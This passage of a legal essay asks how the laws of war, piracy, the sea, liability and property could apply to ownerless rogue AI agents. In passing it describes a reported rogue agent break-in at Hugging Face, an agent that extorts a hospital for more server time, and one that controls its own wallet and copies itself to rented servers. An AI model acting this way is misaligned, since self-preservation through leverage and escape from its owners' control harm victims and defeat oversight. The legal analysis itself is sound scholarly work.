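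### A people that rises without a commander

Inhabitants who take up arms as an invader approaches are the only fighters the law accepts without a commander. Lawyers call this a *levée en masse*, or mass rising. The name is slightly misleading because it comes from a French decree of August 1793, which was a government's order to its citizens, while the modern rule protects people who act without such an order.

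If villagers can be lawful combatants with no officer, uniform or organisation, then command cannot be essential to lawful fighting. An advocate for AI agents could argue that the radar agent might deserve the same exception, because it acts spontaneously, makes no attempt to hide and follows the rules.

Grimal and Pollard ask whether intelligent physical robots could form a mass rising, how many it would take, and how the law should class a swarm. They leave all three questions open. They suggest that prisoner-of-war status might protect a captured robot from being reprogrammed or taken apart for its secrets, and that this protection could help slow the spread of the technology. But captors must also send prisoners home when the fighting ends, and an ownerless agent has no home or government to receive it.

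The treaty's wording gives one reason for the exception, lack of time. The villagers have no commander because the enemy is already approaching, and it would be harsh to punish them for not electing one or waiting for an officer. The exception also suited the small states at the Brussels conference. In February 2022, people in Ukrainian towns made petrol bombs as Russian columns approached. Those who used them openly against the columns may well have qualified for the exception.

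The law can do without a commander in a mass rising for several other reasons. The fighters are defending the place where they live, so there is little doubt about which side they are on. The exception lasts only until they have had time to organise or the enemy has occupied the area, after which they need a commander like anyone else. Each fighter is also a person who can understand a shouted order to surrender and whom a court can try for shooting a prisoner, so the fighters are still responsible for their own acts even without an officer.

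Almost none of this applies to an ownerless agent. An agent that has run for a year can hardly claim it lacked time to organize, and more time would not help, because nobody is coming to take command of it. Running on a server in the invaded country does not make it an inhabitant, and it could move to another country in minutes. Most importantly, it cannot be held responsible for its own acts. The law does without a commander's responsibility for a few days when villagers fight, but each villager is still personally responsible, whereas the agent lacks both kinds of responsibility from the start.

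The exception could cover people who use agents. Suppose the three hundred volunteers all live in the invaded country and release their agents against the approaching army's supply network on the first morning of the war. The *Tallinn Manual* accepts that a mass rising can use cyber operations. The volunteers would then be the combatants, with the agents as their weapons, and the lack of a common commander would not disqualify them.

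The manual's experts were unsure whether people with computer skills are a large enough part of a population to count as a mass rising by themselves. They also doubted that the exception for mass risings covers attacks on targets deep in enemy territory, because historically it concerned repelling an approaching force. An agent sent against the invader's fuel trucks fits that description much better than one sent against a railway a thousand kilometres behind the front. The IT Army as a whole does not fit it, since many of its volunteers lived abroad, its targets included Russian banks, and it was still recruiting long after any initial emergency had passed.

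The volunteers would also have to carry their arms openly, and it is unclear how someone working from a laptop could do that. Even if they could, the exception would protect them only until they had a chance to organise. After a few weeks they would need to join the army or serve under a commander who could direct their agents. Those who did neither would lose their claim to be combatants, even if their agents worked well together.

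## What follows for an agent that fails the test

A volunteer who fails the combatant test may go to prison for stopping a train. The volunteer's AI agent cannot be imprisoned, so if failing the test matters for software, it must have some other consequence.

### What a human fighter loses and keeps

In June 1942 eight German saboteurs came ashore from submarines in New York and Florida, buried their uniforms and set off to blow up American factories and railways. The FBI arrested them before they damaged anything. A military commission sentenced all eight to death, and the United States executed six. If they had stayed in uniform, their captors would have had to hold them as prisoners of war and send them home after the war.

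Combatant privilege is the biggest loss, but the agent also loses the other benefits of prisoner-of-war status. Prisoners of war have to give their captors only their name, rank, date of birth and serial number. A captor that tries them for a crime must use the same courts and procedure as it does for its own soldiers.

Fighters who fail the test still have many legal protections. A captor who doubts a fighter's status must have a tribunal decide it. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I forbids the torture or collective punishment of anyone in the hands of a party to the conflict, and requires that trials be held by an impartial court that presumes the accused innocent. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) its Supreme Court held that Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions protected a Guantánamo detainee without prisoner-of-war status, and that the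 military commission set up to try him was unlawful.

### The same consequences applied to software

An AI agent has no immunity to lose by failing the test. A right to keep silent would not help it much, because captors can read its logs whatever its status. The people named in those logs are at greater risk than the agent.

Release works differently too. An army does not return captured tanks after a war, and it may likewise keep an enemy government's agent as booty. Under the Hague Regulations, an occupying army can seize privately owned communications equipment but must return it and pay compensation when peace comes. If that rule covers software, the trader's heirs might have a claim to the trading agent, but nobody could claim the radar agent.

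Status also affects when the enemy may attack, since soldiers are lawful targets even when asleep. An agent, like the robot medic, may be attacked only if it has become a military objective, whether or not it has a commander. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts did not regard data as an object, so on their view merely deleting an agent would not be an attack. Bombing the building that houses its servers would be, and that building might also hold a hospital's records.

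As a more useful counterpart to the tribunal, investigators could keep a copy of an agent and look for a principal before anyone permanently destroys the agent. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face break-in by encrypting the research prototype it had deactivated, as Gil reports in *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn't Just Hack Hugging Face* (2026). While a tribunal protects the human captive, keeping a copy of an agent protects its victims, who may need the evidence to sue, and anyone investigators might wrongly blame.

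Humane treatment would matter only if software could suffer. Some philosophers think AI systems may deserve moral consideration before anyone can prove they are sentient. If those philosophers are right, a captor would owe that consideration to a government's agent as much as to an ownerless one, just as captors owe humane treatment to both soldiers and saboteurs.

### What the word "brigand" would add

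Lieber's Code let captors deal with guerrillas "summarily", so classing fighters as guerrillas removed legal protections they would otherwise have had. An AI agent has few such protections. The power company can remove an intruder from its own network without asking anyone, and a server company can close an account that breaks its terms. In 2021 the FBI obtained a court's permission to delete malicious software that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers, and nobody had to decide whether the hackers were soldiers or brigands.

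An owner may resist a shutdown. If the power company's lawyers demanded that the security firm destroy a valuable agent over one mistake, the firm might object. Nobody would object on behalf of the agent that the programmer set up to act for itself, but that is because it has no owner, whether or not it is called a brigand.

The label might seem more useful if the agent were running in another country, because it could give a government a reason to act there. Governments have long used the word "pirate" this way.

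### Pirates and the enemy of all humanity

Cicero called the pirate the common enemy of all, which medieval lawyers reworded as "enemy of all humanity". Luban (2018), in *The Enemy of All Humanity*, traces the phrase from pirates to slave traders, then to torturers and the organisers of genocide. Any state that catches a pirate on the high seas may try him. Lawyers usually explain this special rule by the fact that the high seas belong to no state, whereas a robber on land is always in some state's territory.

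Luban thinks that pirates also offended governments by showing contempt for state authority in general. A government could remove this offence by giving a pirate a licence, called a letter of marque, which made him a lawful combatant even though he continued to rob ships. The Declaration of Paris outlawed this practice in 1856.

Like a pirate, an ownerless agent has no government behind it, but its servers are always in some country rather than on the high seas. Letting every state seize such an agent wherever it ran would let every state break into computers in every other state. Software also falls outside the modern treaty definition of piracy, which requires a crew or passengers acting for private ends.

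Luban mentions a less famous rule that fits better. Medieval Italian city-states gave one another jurisdiction over vagabonds, who committed crimes as they wandered from city to city, much as an agent copies itself from country to country. A treaty on this model could let each state shut down the copies on its own territory for damage they had done elsewhere. No state would have to cross a border, though the treaty would do little about copies in countries that didn't join.

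Luban accepts that the phrase "enemy of all humanity" is dangerous but would keep it for the worst international criminals, provided they receive fair trials and humane punishments. De Wilde (2018), in *Enemy of All Humanity*, replies that the phrase has repeatedly helped rulers set up a second system of justice, in which the accused had neither the rights of a criminal suspect nor those of a lawful combatant. In 1580 Philip II of Spain used it against William of Orange, the leader of the Dutch revolt. During the French Revolution, the Jacobins moved from "enemy of humanity" to "enemy of the people", and by 1794 people given that label could be executed without having had a lawyer or any material evidence against them.

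Luban's safeguard cannot work for an AI agent, because no court can try one. Although the agent has no rights to lose, the people around it do. As de Wilde points out, Cicero used the phrase "enemy of humanity" when prosecuting Verres, a Roman governor whom he accused of sheltering pirates, and ended up calling Verres a pirate too. A server company that was slow to remove an ownerless agent could likewise be given the same label as the agent. A government that wanted to get into a rival's data centre would also have a strong motive to claim that an enemy of humanity was inside it. De Wilde's objection seems decisive, at least for AI agents, because the label is not needed to shut an agent down and could easily be used against humans.

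Cicero also held that a promise to a pirate does not bind. Luban objects that this would make it impossible to ransom hostages, although it might also make hostage-taking less profitable. The Dutch jurist Grotius thought such promises were binding because pirates are human, and de Wilde adds that he also had a practical reason: the Roman general Pompey had ended a war with pirates by promising to spare their lives and resettle them. Only the practical reason applies to software. If an ownerless agent locked a hospital's records and offered the key in exchange for another month on its server, the hospital might be wise to keep its promise, at least if other copies of the agent could learn that the hospital had broken it.

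### Ships without nationality

According to Luban, the United States in 1820 and Britain in several nineteenth-century treaties called slave traders pirates, partly because a navy could lawfully board a suspected pirate ship in peacetime. Modern law allows some boardings without the fiction that the crew are pirates. For example, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship on the high seas may board a ship if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality.

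The boarding party first checks the ship's papers. If the suspicion proves groundless and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation. If the ship turns out to be stateless, the United States treats it as subject to American law, while other governments think a state needs some further connection before it can seize the ship or try the crew.

The treatment of stateless ships is a better model for AI agents than piracy, because inspectors do not have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. A network operator could suspend an agent that cannot show who answers for it, and restore it with compensation if a respectable owner came forward. The operator would not need to know whether the agent belonged to a foreign intelligence service or to nobody. The law of the sea also lets states treat a ship as stateless if it sails under two flags and switches between them when convenient,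 so an owner who is evasive about a ship's nationality can lose the protection that nationality brings. Similarly, an intelligence service that concealed its agent's origin would have little basis for objecting if an operator suspended it.

The rule for stateless ships lets investigators act before they know whom an agent serves, which the combatant test requires them to establish first. But the rule does not determine whether the blackout was an act of a foreign state or who must pay for it. It would also work badly until most honest owners had registered their agents, because before then a lack of registration would be no reason for suspicion.

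### Using force to stop a rogue agent

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post by Future of Citizenship on a blog about AI and citizenship law, discusses how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. That depends mostly on where the agent is running and how much damage stopping it would require.

Suppose again that the dead trader's agent runs on servers in a neighbouring country. If the neighbour agrees, the power company's government can help to delete it. If the neighbour refuses, the government might delete the agent remotely. According to the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, a state's attempt to limit another state's ability to use AI-enabled force does not in itself amount to a use of force if it is not forceful and does not harm third states. Deleting the agent would probably not be a use of force either, if it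 damaged nothing else.

The deletion might still violate the neighbour's sovereignty. The government could then plead necessity. The International Law Commission's rules allow this plea if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if doing so does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. The Commission's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no government protested.

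The tanker is a much better comparison than a pirate ship. Britain acted against a dangerous object without accusing it or its crew of being anyone's enemy. The plea of necessity does not require that anyone broke the law, so it could cover an agent with no principal. But the government would struggle to show an imminent danger after a single accidental blackout, and it would first have to ask the neighbour for help.

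Bombing the data centre would need a far stronger justification. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Some governments, including the United States, claim a right to use force in self-defence against an armed group in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to deal with the group. Lawyers have used this argument to defend the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Other governments reject this argument, partly because the country where the force is used may not have attacked anyone.

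Extending the doctrine to ownerless agents would be a mistake in nearly every case. The doctrine depends on a group having chosen to attack, whereas the trader's agent tripped the breakers by accident. Bombing the data centre could kill its technicians, and copies of the agent might survive in other countries. The argument for force would be more serious if an agent were about to cause mass deaths and the host government refused to act. Even then, the case would rest on the scale of the danger and the lack of any other way to avert it, regardless of whether the agent had passed the combatant test.

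Governments have not agreed on any of this. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed in light of technology leaders' warnings about it. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers who clarify how existing law applies to cyber operations. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that more than 100 leading experts signed each of the group's statements and that the group plans to address AI next. Such a statement would not bind governments, but a clear one on remote deletion would give them a position to accept or dispute.

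### Making the developer pay

Shutting down the agent would not compensate the town for its blackout. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt whether existing law covers rogue agents. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in the law, especially for the companies that develop the models. On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack into other people's systems.

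California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) observes that such laws assume a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, and wants policymakers to require traceability before the inevitable harms force courts to improvise. The statute would prevent the trader's estate from blaming the agent, but it would not help a victim who could not find anyone in the chain. Even a victim who found someone would still have to prove the rest of the case.

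Strict liability would make that easier, because the defendant must pay even if nobody was careless. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes it as one way courts have coped when complicated technology makes it hard to establish what caused an accident or whether it was foreseeable. For the trader's agent, the obvious defendant would be the company that trained the model inside it, since that company probably still exists and has money. The power company would not have to prove that anyone commanded the agent or intended the blackout. The combatant test could establish only that nobody commanded the agent, which would not get the power company any compensation.

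But the developer may never have heard of the trader, and suing it might seem like suing a steelworks because someone made a sword from its steel. A defender of strict liability could answer that the developer was able to watch for agents whose owners had fallen silent, and can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. That answer is good if the agent must connect to the developer's servers whenever it uses the model, because the developer can cut it off. It is much weaker if the trader downloaded the model and ran it independently. The combatant test handles this difference better because it depends on who could make the agent obey, while strict liability could make a developer pay the same amount in either case.

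A very large accident could also cost more than any developer can pay. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In 2024, Weil suggested that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, so that companies would pay for the risk while they still could. A developer might then owe far more for a short blackout than the value of the spoiled food, if a court could estimate how close the town had come to a catastrophe.

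*The Agent Economy* (2026) considers ways to compensate victims that depend less on the developer. A human sponsor could accept full liability, every agent could carry insurance, or an agent could post a cryptocurrency deposit that victims could claim from. The paper recommends starting mainly with sponsors and moving gradually towards insurance and deposits. It objects that sponsors would keep tight control of their agents to limit their own liability.

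Under the combatant test, a sponsor's value lies in its tight control of the agent. A deposit would remain after the trader's death and might compensate the town for its first blackout, but nobody would be supervising the agent before a second blackout. Insurance could work better if the insurer refused to renew the policy of an agent that had lost its owner. An agent that lives by theft could operate without insurance or a deposit.

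### Finding the agent a new owner

The law could give an ownerless agent an owner instead of looking for somebody to pay for it. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, sends them to subscribers and collects their payments. It would keep running even if the record of its ownership disappeared. Fagan worries mainly about tax. An unowned service that pays no tax could undercut competitors that pay it, and owners might hide their connection to an agent to gain that advantage.

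Fagan would use two old rules of property law to decide who owns an agent. Under accession, the owner of a thing also owns what is closely connected to it, so an agent that people can trace to its creator belongs to the creator. An untraceable agent on a server that only one person or company uses belongs to that user. The second rule gives a wild animal to whoever catches it. Under that rule, an untraceable agent in a commercial data centre would go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it. The government or a charity could pay a bounty for agents that no one would otherwise have reason to catch.

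Under this rule, a taker who gained control of the trader's agent would become its principal, and could correct it, stop it and answer for it from then on. This would supply the missing commander, which applying the combatant test cannot do. The rule could also give security firms a reason to hunt for ownerless agents that no government has noticed.

Letting whoever takes control of an agent keep it is riskier when the agent can break into power grids. A criminal gang might well gain access first, and it would then have a legal claim to a hacking tool. A programmer who had supposedly deleted the agent's passwords could secretly keep one, let the agent do its damage, and later "find" it and collect the bounty. For agents that have caused serious harm, a safer rule would pay the bounty only for handing the agent over to the authorities. The rule would also have to specify who pays for any blackout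 the agent had already caused, because few honest people would take an agent if they became liable for two years of unpaid claims.

### Making the agent answerable

Legal personhood would let victims sue an agent even if nobody took it over. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately, so an agent could be sanctioned without gaining a vote. It would need a stable address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that people could find it and enforce a judgment. A court could then take the trading agent's profits to pay for the blackout without proving anything about the trader.

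An agent's money could run out long before the victims had recovered their losses. Personhood would also leave the agent without a human to command it, although a guardian might fill part of that gap. Leibo and colleagues discuss New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. The Crown and the Māori groups with interests in the river each choose one person to speak for it. A court could similarly appoint a guardian to manage an ownerless agent's money, answer claims and decide whether the agent should keep running. The guardian would come close to being a responsible commander if somebody could recover the passwords, but without them it could only speak for the agent, not control it.

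P. A. Lopez, the founder of the AI Rights Institute, argues that tracing agents to their makers will not be enough. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026), Lopez notes that California could sue over the Hugging Face break-in because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez then imagines Lucy, an agent that has moved its money into a wallet only it controls and copied itself to a rented server. No one has documented such a system yet, Lopez says, but existing technology could produce one. Lopez thinks neither destroying such agents on sight nor waiting to learn whether they are sentient would work, and wants a credit system for AI instead.

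A credit record could influence how an agent behaves in future if it needs other people's cooperation, whereas a test of its present status cannot. For the trader's agent, a bad record would have much the same effect as an expired credential. But a record is tied to an identity, and an agent that can copy itself may be able to start again under a new one. An agent that steals its computing power would have even less reason to care about its record.

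Personhood and credit records also work poorly when an agent's principal is hiding. If the foreign intelligence service's agent counted as a person with its own wallet, the power company might win a judgment, empty the wallet and never learn who had ordered the blackout. The agent would take the blame, and the service would lose only the money in the wallet. The combatant test is more useful here because investigators applying it must ask which party the agent belongs to, so they keep looking for a government. Finding one would not guarantee payment, since foreign states are often immune from lawsuits, and the town might have to rely on its own government to demand compensation.
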